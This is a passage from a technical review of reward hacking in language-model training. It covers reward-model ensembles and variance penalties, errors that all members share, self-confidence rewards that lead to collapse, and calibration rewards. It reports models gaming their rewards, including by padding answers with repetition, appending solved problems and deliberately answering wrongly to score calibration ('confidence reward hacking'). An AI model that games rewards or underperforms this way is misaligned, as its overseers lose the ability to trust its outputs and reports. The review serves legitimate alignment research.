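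The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. In the best-of-N case, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. It discourages good and bad changes alike, and in these experiments it had about the same effect as stopping training early. An uncertainty penalty is meant to be more selective.

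### Three rules for combining reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning the rewards R₁ to Rₖ from k models into one number:

Mean: R̄ = (1/k) · Σ Rᵢ

Worst member: min Rᵢ

Variance penalty: R̄ − λ · (1/k) · Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)²

An answer that exploits an error in one model gets a high reward from that model and ordinary rewards from the others. The mean dilutes the error, and the worst-member rule ignores it. The variance penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the models' disagreement, with a weight λ that the developer chooses.

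Their experiment followed the 2022 design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

In best-of-N selection with N up to 12,500, the ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-member rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but averaging the members' scores led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy.

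Overoptimisation was harder to control with PPO. Both conservative rules reduced it, but stopping it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final score. With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean reward, but only by about 20% during training with the variance penalty. The variance penalty therefore kept the language model away from outputs on which the reward models disagreed.

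Training and running several full reward models takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead keeps one base model fixed and trains five small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the adapters amounted to 1.25% of the parameters. Ordinary adapters were too similar, so the paper adds a term to the training objective that rewards differences between their weight matrices.

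On a dialogue dataset, the diverse ensemble predicted human preferences with 72.0% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 68.5% for a single, fully trained model. Its calibration error was 48.5%, compared with 49.6% for the ordinary adapters and 51.5% for the single model. Errors this large would make any of these scores useless as a probability, but the size of the errors depends on how the researchers converted rewards into probabilities.

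Diversity among the adapters mattered more during optimisation. Disagreement among ordinary adapters rose steeply early on, so it couldn't separate good outputs from overoptimised ones, whereas disagreement among diverse adapters rose gradually. In a summarisation task, training on the diverse ensemble's mean reward still led to clear overoptimisation, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of the ensemble's rewards from that mean eliminated it.

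Some ensembles need even less compute because their members share the whole language model and differ only in a final scoring layer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten such layers, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, that still gave different scores to the same answers. But *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of adapters were more effective than ensembles of scoring layers against reward hacking, the exploitation of errors in a reward model.

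### An example with three reward models

Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same question, and the variance penalty has a weight of λ = 1. One answer is good. Another is poor but exploits an error in the first model. The third is equally poor but exploits an error that all three models share.

| Answer | Rewards | Mean | Worst member | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
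| Good | 5, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Exploits one model's error | 9.5, 3, 3 | 5.2 | 3.0 | −4.2 |
| Exploits a shared error | 8.9, 9.0, 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.9 | 9.0 |

Selecting by the first model's score alone would pick the answer that exploits that model's error. All three rules rank that answer below the good one, but the mean does so only because the error is moderate. If a search found a version that the first model scored above 12, its mean score would exceed 6 and the mean rule would prefer it to the good answer, while the other two rules would still reject it.

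The answer that exploits the shared error wins under every rule. Its rewards have a variance of only 0.007, compared with 0.67 for the good answer's, so a larger penalty increases its lead over the good answer, which is 3 + 0.66·λ.

A deferral rule based on disagreement would make the same mistake. It would send the answer with rewards of 9.5, 3 and 3 to a human and accept the one with 8.9, 9.0 and 9.1.

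### What disagreement can measure

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that this limit applies to any rule that uses only the models' own scores. In the simplest version of their analysis, each model's error on an answer is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u, all independent of one another. For k models with equally variable individual errors:

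Variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k

Expected disagreement = ((k − 1)/k) · Var(u)

The shared part does not appear in the second line. Adding models reduces the individual part of the mean's error but not the shared part.

No calculation on the scores alone can recover the error that all the reward models share. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be unchanged. Rewards of 8.9, 9.0 and 9.1 are therefore equally compatible with an excellent answer that the models score correctly and a poor one that they all overrate by six points. Distinguishing the two cases requires outside evidence, such as a human label or an exact check of the answer. The same limit applies to agreement among several samples from one language model.

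If the errors of k models have an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the ensemble is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)·ρ) independent models. At a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than two. In one set of tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab found that four were equivalent to about 1.5.

The error left after averaging reward models matters more when a system selects the highest-scoring answer. Suppose it selects from 1,000 equally good answers, and each model's error is normal with a standard deviation of 1. By the formula for the optimizer's curse, a single model overstates the selected answer's quality by 3.24 on average. The mean of five models would overstate it by 1.45 if their errors were independent, and by 2.51 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, the mean of an unlimited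 number of models would still overstate it by 2.29.

### Errors that reward models share

How much reward models have in common depends partly on the pretrained models they were built from. To study this in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, for each of three tasks.

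The resulting 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged on outputs that one of them had selected. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score was 2.21 higher than for a single unselected summary. The scores from models that shared its pretraining rose by 89% of this amount, and those from models with a different pretraining by only 76%. Models with a common pretraining therefore seem to share some errors that separately pretrained models do not.

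Ensembles showed the same pattern. The table gives the win rates of selected answers against the unoptimised model's, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Reward used for selection | Summaries, best of 64 | Dialogue, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five models, same pretraining: mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five models, separate pretraining: mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five models, separate pretraining: mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
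| Five models, separate pretraining: worst member | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the errors. The researchers therefore repeated the evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data. PaLM 2 also rated the ensembles above single models, but its ratings for dialogue showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

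Reinforcement learning moves further from the original model than best-of-N does, and it still led to overoptimisation in some runs. With the smallest reward models, weakening the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 lowered the judge's average score for summaries from −0.46 to −1.78 when training used a single reward model, and from −0.34 to −0.82 when it used the mean of five separately pretrained reward models.

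The researchers also looked for specific exploits that survived in ensembles with separate pretraining, and found five:

- In dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became much shorter.
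- Those news summaries also left out numbers, which made them vaguer.

In the training data, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and every reward model learned this preference. Optimisation then made summaries far longer than any in the data, and all the models kept rewarding the extra length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, because all members extrapolate in the same way. This is what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart, whereas the ensemble mostly protects against regressional Goodhart.

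This helps to explain why Coste and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They used the same gold model to label the training data and to score the final results, and the label errors they added were random. Random errors don't bias all the ensemble members towards lists or long answers, whereas human preference data can, because every member learns from the same data.

Models from different developers can also make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested language models on multiple-choice questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, since each question has only a few wrong options. Still, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least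 one model was right on 98.4%.

### The cost in good outputs

Reward models also disagree about good answers, especially unusual ones. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can be too conservative with high-quality outputs close to the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the plain mean usually performed best or nearly best, and that subtracting the standard deviation did 1.9 percentage points worse in dialogue. Being more cautious helped only for summaries with smaller reward models, whose scores were probably noisier, and the gain was slight.

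The variance penalty is flawed because it can favour an answer that every model scores lower than another. Suppose the three models in the example give a fourth answer 6, 7 and 12. Each model scores it higher than the good answer, which gets 5, 6 and 7. But the fourth answer's variance is 6.9, so its penalised reward is only 1.4, and the rule picks the good answer instead.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain where this comes from. They derive all three rules from one formula for a cautious reward:

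−b · ln( (1/k) · Σ exp(−Rᵢ/b) )

The full formula gives the mean reward when b is very large and the lowest reward from any member when b is close to zero. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b) approximates this formula and matches it exactly when the distribution of possible rewards is normal. Otherwise, the penalty can push an answer's reward below the lowest one any member gave it, as happened to the answer with rewards of 9.5, 3 and 3. For λ = 1, the full formula gives that answer 3.2 instead of −4.2. It gives the fourth answer 6.5 and the good answer 5.5, which restores the order in which every model ranks them. The answer that exploits the shared error still gets the highest reward, 9.0.

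Small ensembles also measure disagreement poorly. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error of the variance estimated from five members at 71%. A search for high penalised rewards therefore tends to find answers on which the members agree by chance, so the uncertainty score is also subject to the optimizer's curse.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Ensembles remain the most common way to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of such methods. It found that the quality of the estimates depended most on the model's size and the model it was initialised from. Most earlier studies had started from general-purpose language models and could have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) considers ensembles too computationally demanding for large models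 during training, and instead gives less weight to answers for which a single reward model gives a wide uncertainty interval.

Whether the penalty adds much to plain averaging is less clear. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of combining or choosing among five reward models to select the best of 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. On average, ensembles of five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, and overstated the quality of the selected answer less. But selection with the uncertainty penalty was correct on 10.8% of the 120 test problems and selection by the plain mean on 10.0%, a difference of one problem. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 36.7% of the problems. The model that wrote the answers was very weak, so the test could have missed a modest benefit.

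*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks sets of items, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation of its reward models' scores from their mean. Each model receives a different part of the data, which should make their errors less alike. Its developers note that the method does not correct a bias shared by all the models, and their experiments don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the ensemble. The most favourable recent result comes from simulated control and decision tasks rather than language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% by discounting rewards for both ensemble disagreement and inconsistency among human raters.

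*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that training language models against ensembles of four reward models still led to overoptimisation, with either the variance penalty or the worst-member rule. The paper traced the problem to unfamiliar answers. When every word in an answer could plausibly occur at that point in the reward model's training data, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons. For other answers, agreement was 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

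Their alternative is to measure unfamiliarity directly. The reward model also learns to predict the next word in its own training data, and the training algorithm assigns the lowest possible value to any word that this prediction rules out. In their experiments, the gold score kept rising. This method could catch a shared error that disagreement misses, if the error appears only on unfamiliar answers. But it assumes that the reward model is reliable on familiar answers, so it can't correct a bias in the preference data. The experiments relied on a gold model instead of people.

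Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

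where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit. The bound holds however one turns the comparisons into a reward, so within this model no ensemble rule can get around it. For best-of-N, it implies that the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted square-root pattern closely.

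Outside evidence can reveal errors shared by an ensemble's members, but a lot of it is needed. Afrin and Shihab used two independent measures of quality to estimate the ensemble's error, and from that derived a guarantee on how far a selected answer can fall short of the best candidate. With 80 pairs of answers, the guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful. They estimate that a precise one would require about 100,000 pairs.

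## Language models rewarded for their own confidence

An uncertainty penalty adjusts a reward derived from human judgments. In 2025, several research groups removed the human judgments and trained language models with the models' own confidence as the only reward. The confidence score then becomes the training target, with no outside evidence to correct it.

### Training without an answer key

Language models that solve mathematics and programming problems get much of their skill from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program compares the final answers with a key or runs the code against tests, and training makes the successful solutions more likely.

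This method needs an answer key or a set of tests for every problem. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that experts have to write the solutions in mathematics, and that programming needs thorough tests and an environment to run them in. Creative writing and open-ended questions may have many good answers, according to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Both papers also anticipate models whose work people can no longer judge reliably.

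Confidence is an attractive substitute because it takes little computation to measure and, on ordinary questions, is often higher for correct answers. Zhao and colleagues also expected the reward to encourage more detailed reasoning, since a model's confidence in an answer may rise when it works the answer out step by step.

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It samples a group of answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

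advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Researchers can replace the answer key with a confidence score without changing anything else.

### Entropy, self-certainty and majority vote

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At position t it assigns a probability pₜ(v) to every token v in its vocabulary V. For an answer of T tokens, the three best-known rewards are:

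Negative entropy: −(1/T) · Σₜ H(pₜ), where H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) · ln p(v)

Self-certainty: (1/T) · Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) = −(1/(T·|V|)) · Σₜ Σᵥ ln(|V| · pₜ(v))

Majority vote: 1 if the final answer is the most common one among N samples, and 0 otherwise

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents RENT, a method that rewards low entropy. Intuitor (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rewards self-certainty, which is the KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the model's prediction. TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025) popularized the majority vote as a reward.

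Entropy and self-certainty can disagree about which prediction is more confident. The table shows both for a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Probabilities of the next token | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.17 | 2.08 |
| 49.99%, 49.99%, 0.01%, 0.01% | 0.70 | 3.57 |

The prediction that gives a single token 97% is the most confident by entropy. Self-certainty is highest for the even split between two tokens, because that measure depends heavily on how small the other tokens' probabilities are.

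None of the three formulas contains the correct answer. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is 13 but most of the sampled answers are 4. The majority vote then gives 4 the full reward and 13 nothing.

### Early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. They compared rewarding self-certainty with rewarding agreement with an answer key and with rewarding agreement with the most common answer in each group. GSM8K and MATH500 are sets of mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench tests code writing, and CRUXEval-O tests predicting the output of short programs.

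| Test | Before training | Answer key | Most common answer | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |

The model trained on self-certainty scored almost as well in mathematics as the one trained with the answer key, and better on code, which was not in the training data. It also improved faster at first, scoring 61.8% on MATH500 after ten updates, compared with 59.6% for the model trained with the key.

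These runs were short, about 59 updates for one pass through 7,500 problems at 128 per update. Scores after ten updates were slightly higher than the final ones (81.1% against 79.2% on GSM8K), though differences this small could be chance.

RENT raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 11.0% to 27.0% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, and from 76.2% to 82.3% on MATH500. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained on the test problems themselves, without their answers, for every benchmark except GSM8K. The gain on GSM8K was half a percentage point. Some of the improvement came from learning to present answers in the required format. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 7.5 percentage points with RENT, 2.5 with a reward for correct formatting alone, and 2.6 with a random reward.

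Zhao and colleagues also found that the model learned to exploit the reward when a frozen copy of the original model computed the self-certainty. After about 100 updates, the model in training began appending an already solved problem to its answer, which raised its reward while accuracy collapsed. They saw no such exploit when the model in training computed its own self-certainty, and they concluded that a score that changes along with the model prevents it. Longer experiments in 2026 cast doubt on this conclusion.

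### How an update sharpens the majority

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what these rewards do to a model's answers. Their derivation starts from the usual objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The policy that maximises it has a known form:

new probability of y = (old probability of y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

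Here y is a complete response, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the majority vote, r is 1 for every response that ends in the majority answer and 0 for all others. Responses with the majority answer therefore gain a factor of e^(1/β) before the division by Z. If the majority answer has a share p of the probability, its new share is

p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

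Dividing p′ by 1 − p′ removes Z and leaves a simpler rule for the odds:

p′/(1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

Each ideal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If that answer starts with a 40% share, its odds are 0.67. With β = 1, three successive updates raise the odds to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.4, or shares of 64%, 83% and 93%. The calculation is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong.

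The effect on accuracy depends on how often the majority answer is right. Suppose it is right on 60% of problems, and on the rest the correct answer starts with a 30% share.

| Ideal updates | Share of the majority answer | Share of the correct answer where the majority is wrong | Accuracy over all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 46% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 53% |
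| 3 | 93% | 3.5% | 57% |

Accuracy approaches 60%, the score of a majority vote over the original model's answers. Sharpening alone can therefore produce a large early gain without teaching the model anything new, while nearly eliminating the correct answer on questions where the majority answer was wrong.

Each update in real training moves the model only a small step towards the ideal update. He and colleagues trained a model on four problems separately, with 1,024 samples per update. In each case the majority answer stayed the same, and over 50 updates its share rose from between 7% and 15% to between 98.5% and 99.8%.

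The proof covers only the majority vote. For most of the other confidence rewards, He and colleagues sketch a similar argument that an already likely response gets a higher reward, which makes it even more likely. Self-certainty also favours concentrated predictions, but it needs a separate argument because an unlikely response can have high self-certainty too.

### Rising reward and falling accuracy

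He and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using the majority vote of eight samples as the reward. On three competition tests, it at first matched or beat the same model trained with an answer key. With further training, the majority reward kept rising while test accuracy fell, as did the agreement between the majority reward and the true reward.

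In experiments with five confidence rewards, nearly every tested setting of the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and KL penalty eventually led to a decline. Even with the most stable settings combined, the model collapsed after around 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the data.

The collapse came sooner with more samples per problem. It came within 180 updates with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data. A larger vote identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, but it also trains the model more strongly towards that answer.

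The sharpening theorem doesn't fully account for the collapse. It assumes that the majority answer to each problem never changes, in which case accuracy should settle near the original model's majority-vote score. But He and colleagues count a run as collapsed when fewer than 1% of the majority rewards match the true ones. If a model's sampled answers agree on nearly every problem, almost all its majority answers must then be wrong, including many that were right before. Updates made for some problems therefore seem to make the answers to others wrong. This could happen if the model learns to give the same answer to every question, which also produces full agreement.

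Experiments on single problems, where no such interference is possible, fit the theorem better. He et al. trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500, with the average log-probability of the tokens as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

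How long a model can train before it collapses depends on what it already knows. In a comparison across model families, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by update 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by update 200, but a version of the Qwen model fine-tuned on long worked solutions remained stable throughout. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also found that self-generated rewards worked for Qwen models in mathematics and science, which were common in their pretraining data, but not for Llama models. A small Llama model did improve once they had trained it on more mathematical text and on examples of explicit reasoning.

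He and colleagues use the time a model takes to collapse as a diagnostic. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. Measuring the time to collapse needs no answer key and takes less than a fifth as many tokens as that training.

### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

Different confidence rewards lead to different failures, most of which follow from the formulas.

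The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token a probability of 99%, a response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of 0.00004 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.37. Cutting the length by nine tenths multiplies the reward by about 8,500, even though the confidence per token stays the same. Models that He and colleagues trained on this reward wrote shorter and shorter answers. When Zhao and colleagues used the logarithm of this probability as the reward, both length and accuracy dropped quickly.

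Averaging over tokens removes this preference for short answers but lets a model raise its reward by padding. A phrase that has already occurred several times is easy to predict, so repeating it adds tokens with low entropy. If a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, adding 400 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 lowers the average to 0.11. He and colleagues tested two such rewards, average entropy and average log-probability, and both led to repetitive text. In the most extreme case, Zhao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for low entropy, and after a few updates the model repeated the same character in response to any prompt.

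Models rewarded by majority vote or self-certainty declined more slowly. The vote considers only the final answer, so shortening or repeating text raises the reward only if it makes the answers agree more often. He et al. suggest that self-certainty leads to a slower decline because it compares each prediction with a uniform distribution instead of directly rewarding high probability. However, self-certainty is also averaged over tokens, so padding may still inflate it. The appended problem that raised the frozen copy's scores was a form of padding.

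### Confidence rewards for code

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar study on programming, where the majority vote is hard to use because two correct programs can look very different. They compared four confidence rewards with real tests, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6,753 programming problems. Xuandong Zhao and Dawn Song worked on both this study and Intuitor.

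The confidence rewards did well early on. With the entropy reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% after 30 updates, whereas training with tests reached 15.4% after 100. Accuracy then levelled off or declined with all four confidence rewards, and with self-certainty it fell to 9.3% by update 200.

In the main comparison, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by update 100, compared with about 5,300 for the model trained with tests. All four rewards were averages over tokens, so the shrinkage did not come from multiplying probabilities, which gives longer responses lower scores. A likely reason is that exploratory reasoning contains many hard-to-predict words, and leaving it out raises the average. Words typical of reasoning became less than half as frequent. Predictable text can also be long, and in some other runs responses grew to nearly the limit of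 8,192 tokens.

Training on confidence also made confidence worse at separating right solutions from wrong ones. Jin and colleagues found that after 105 updates, confidence had risen for both, and the gap between them was smaller than in the model trained with tests. A threshold set before such training would accept more wrong solutions afterward, and there might no longer be a good threshold to replace it. Zhao and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH500, where confidence separated right from wrong answers better after training with Intuitor than after training with an answer key. Their much shorter training may explain the difference.

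Both 2026 studies tested whether a KL penalty could prevent the collapse. With a penalty weight (β) of 0.005, He and colleagues delayed the collapse of majority-vote training by only about 40 updates. Their formula suggests why the penalty was so weak. With the original model as a fixed reference and β = 1, the majority answer's share in the example would stop at 64%. With β = 0.005, its odds could grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, about 10⁸⁷, before the penalty balanced the reward.

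With the same weight, Jin and colleagues found that the penalty slowed the rise in confidence and the loss of variety but did not stop the decline. Under self-certainty training, accuracy was 13.0% at update 80 with the penalty and 9.3% at update 200 without it, although some of this difference may come from the longer run. With the entropy reward, the penalty shortened responses from near the length limit to about 1,000 tokens, and final accuracy was 12.7% with it and 13.9% without it. For the other two rewards, final accuracy was 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points higher with the penalty.

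Qwen3-4B did not fit the pattern. It reached 41.5% on LiveCodeBench when rewarded for self-certainty, compared with 34.6% when rewarded using real tests, and it kept this lead until training ended at update 105. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater capacity. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a coding model with 7 billion parameters collapsed much as the smallest one had. On another set of LiveCodeBench problems, the two rewards gave about equal results.

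### Small datasets and test-time training

Training on a small set of problems can avoid collapse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 updates on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, using the majority vote as the reward. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the true reward fell. Runs on the smaller sets were also stable when repeated with three random seeds.

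They think a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 updates, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which supports this view.

Small sets occur naturally in test-time training, where a model trains on the problems it has to answer, without their solutions. On 40 problems from the AMC, another school competition, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and it also improved on the AIME. When Jin and colleagues used self-certainty as the reward on 279 programming problems, accuracy fell from 16% to 10%, though the decline came later than in ordinary training. Their set was larger and their reward was different, so the two results don't contradict each other.

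The confidence score can also become uninformative while accuracy stays stable. On the set of 32 problems, the model eventually gave nearly the same answer every time it tried a given problem. Agreement between samples then no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, and a system that defers when samples disagree would pass almost none of these problems to a human.

### Gains from wrong majorities

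He and colleagues also chose 32 training problems on which the original model's majority answer was almost always wrong and made up more than 40% of its answers. After 100 updates, none of the majority answers on these problems was right, but accuracy on the AIME and AMC problems still improved.

In a smaller experiment, they trained the model on six problems, one at a time, rewarding mostly wrong responses. The model then correctly answered two problems outside the training set that it had previously got wrong. This test was rather favourable, since the model had also begun answering those two problems correctly when trained on them directly.

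Sharpening the answers to each problem separately cannot explain another of their results. They used the majority vote to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 30 AIME problems of 2024. A single answer from the trained model was right 68.1% of the time, while a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the original model scored 50.8%. If training had only made the original majority answers more likely, accuracy could not have exceeded the score of that vote. The model must have learned something on some problems that helped with others.

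Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation. Each problem in a batch contributes a change to the model's parameters, and training applies the sum of these changes. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. The effect of wrong majority answers therefore depends on whether their errors add up across problems.

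When the majority answer is wrong on 77 of the 256 problems in a batch, the errors sum to about √77 ≈ 9 times the size of one error if they point in unrelated directions, and to 77 times if they all point the same way. The useful part of the update points in a shared direction, so in a large batch it outweighs unrelated errors. Only shared errors remain, as with an ensemble of reward models.

In five models, the majority-vote errors were about as unrelated to one another as those of a random reward, and the expected update pointed in the same direction as one based on an answer key. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update raised the expected true reward on 82% of them. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the labels from an answer key didn't change the direction of the update, but reversing the same share by a response-length rule applied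 to all problems ruined it.

Rewards for confidence fell short in these tests because they favour the same kind of response on every problem. This fits the results on repetition and short answers, which are errors that spread across all problems at once. The majority vote does better at first, but Wilson and colleagues found that training with an answer key was still ahead at the end of the run. They expect the vote to fail where wrong answers reflect a widespread misconception.

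*Dual Consensus* (2026) tries to make the majority vote more reliable by voting in two stages, so that a second set of more exploratory samples can overrule a wrong majority. The method still relies entirely on the model's own answers, so it offers little protection against an error that appears in both stages.

### Checking answers instead of counting them

He and colleagues consider external verification the more promising way to train at scale. Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. A computer can run a program against tests or check a formal proof step by step, and the result does not depend on the model's confidence. The check stays equally strict as the model improves, whereas a reward based on the model's own probabilities changes with every update.

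Their own experiment was only a partial test. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and had the model check its own solutions by following written instructions. Around update 200, the model began to exploit errors in these checks, and the share of correct rewards fell. That share then recovered and stayed above 50%, while true accuracy kept rising. Final accuracy was much higher than with a confidence reward based on log-probability, but that reward had been one of the least stable in the earlier tests. The experiment did not include the majority vote.

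The model also had to be capable enough to do the checks. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two versions of the instructions. The version trained to follow instructions learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Countdown is an easy case because checking a solution takes only simple arithmetic. For tasks with no such check, the verdict would again be the model's assessment of its own work.

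## Language models rewarded for accurate answers and honest confidence

The confidence rewards in the previous section used no information about which answers were right. With an answer key, a developer can also compare the model's confidence with whether its answer was right, and reward honest reports. The model's response includes an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. The model earns f(c) if the answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. Ordinary training with an answer key is the special case f = 1 and g = 0, where the stated confidence has no effect on the reward and a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer.

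### Why a proper scoring rule is not enough

The obvious choice for f and g is a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier penalty with its sign reversed:

f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence c equals p, the true chance that the answer is right. But the model also chooses the answer, and if it reports honestly, its expected reward is −p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and negative in between. A model that is right 90% of the time and says so gets −0.09 on average. A model that writes nonsense and reports a confidence of 0 gets 0, the highest possible reward. The rule favors answers whose correctness is easy to predict, and it is much easier to guarantee a wrong answer than a right one.

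Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, use the term "confidence reward hacking" for cases where a model answers wrongly, or declines to answer where that counts as wrong, because it can then state its chance of success accurately. The model need not intend to cheat, since training reinforces whichever responses earn more reward. When the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B on the Brier penalty alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets they tried.

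### Adding a reward for being right

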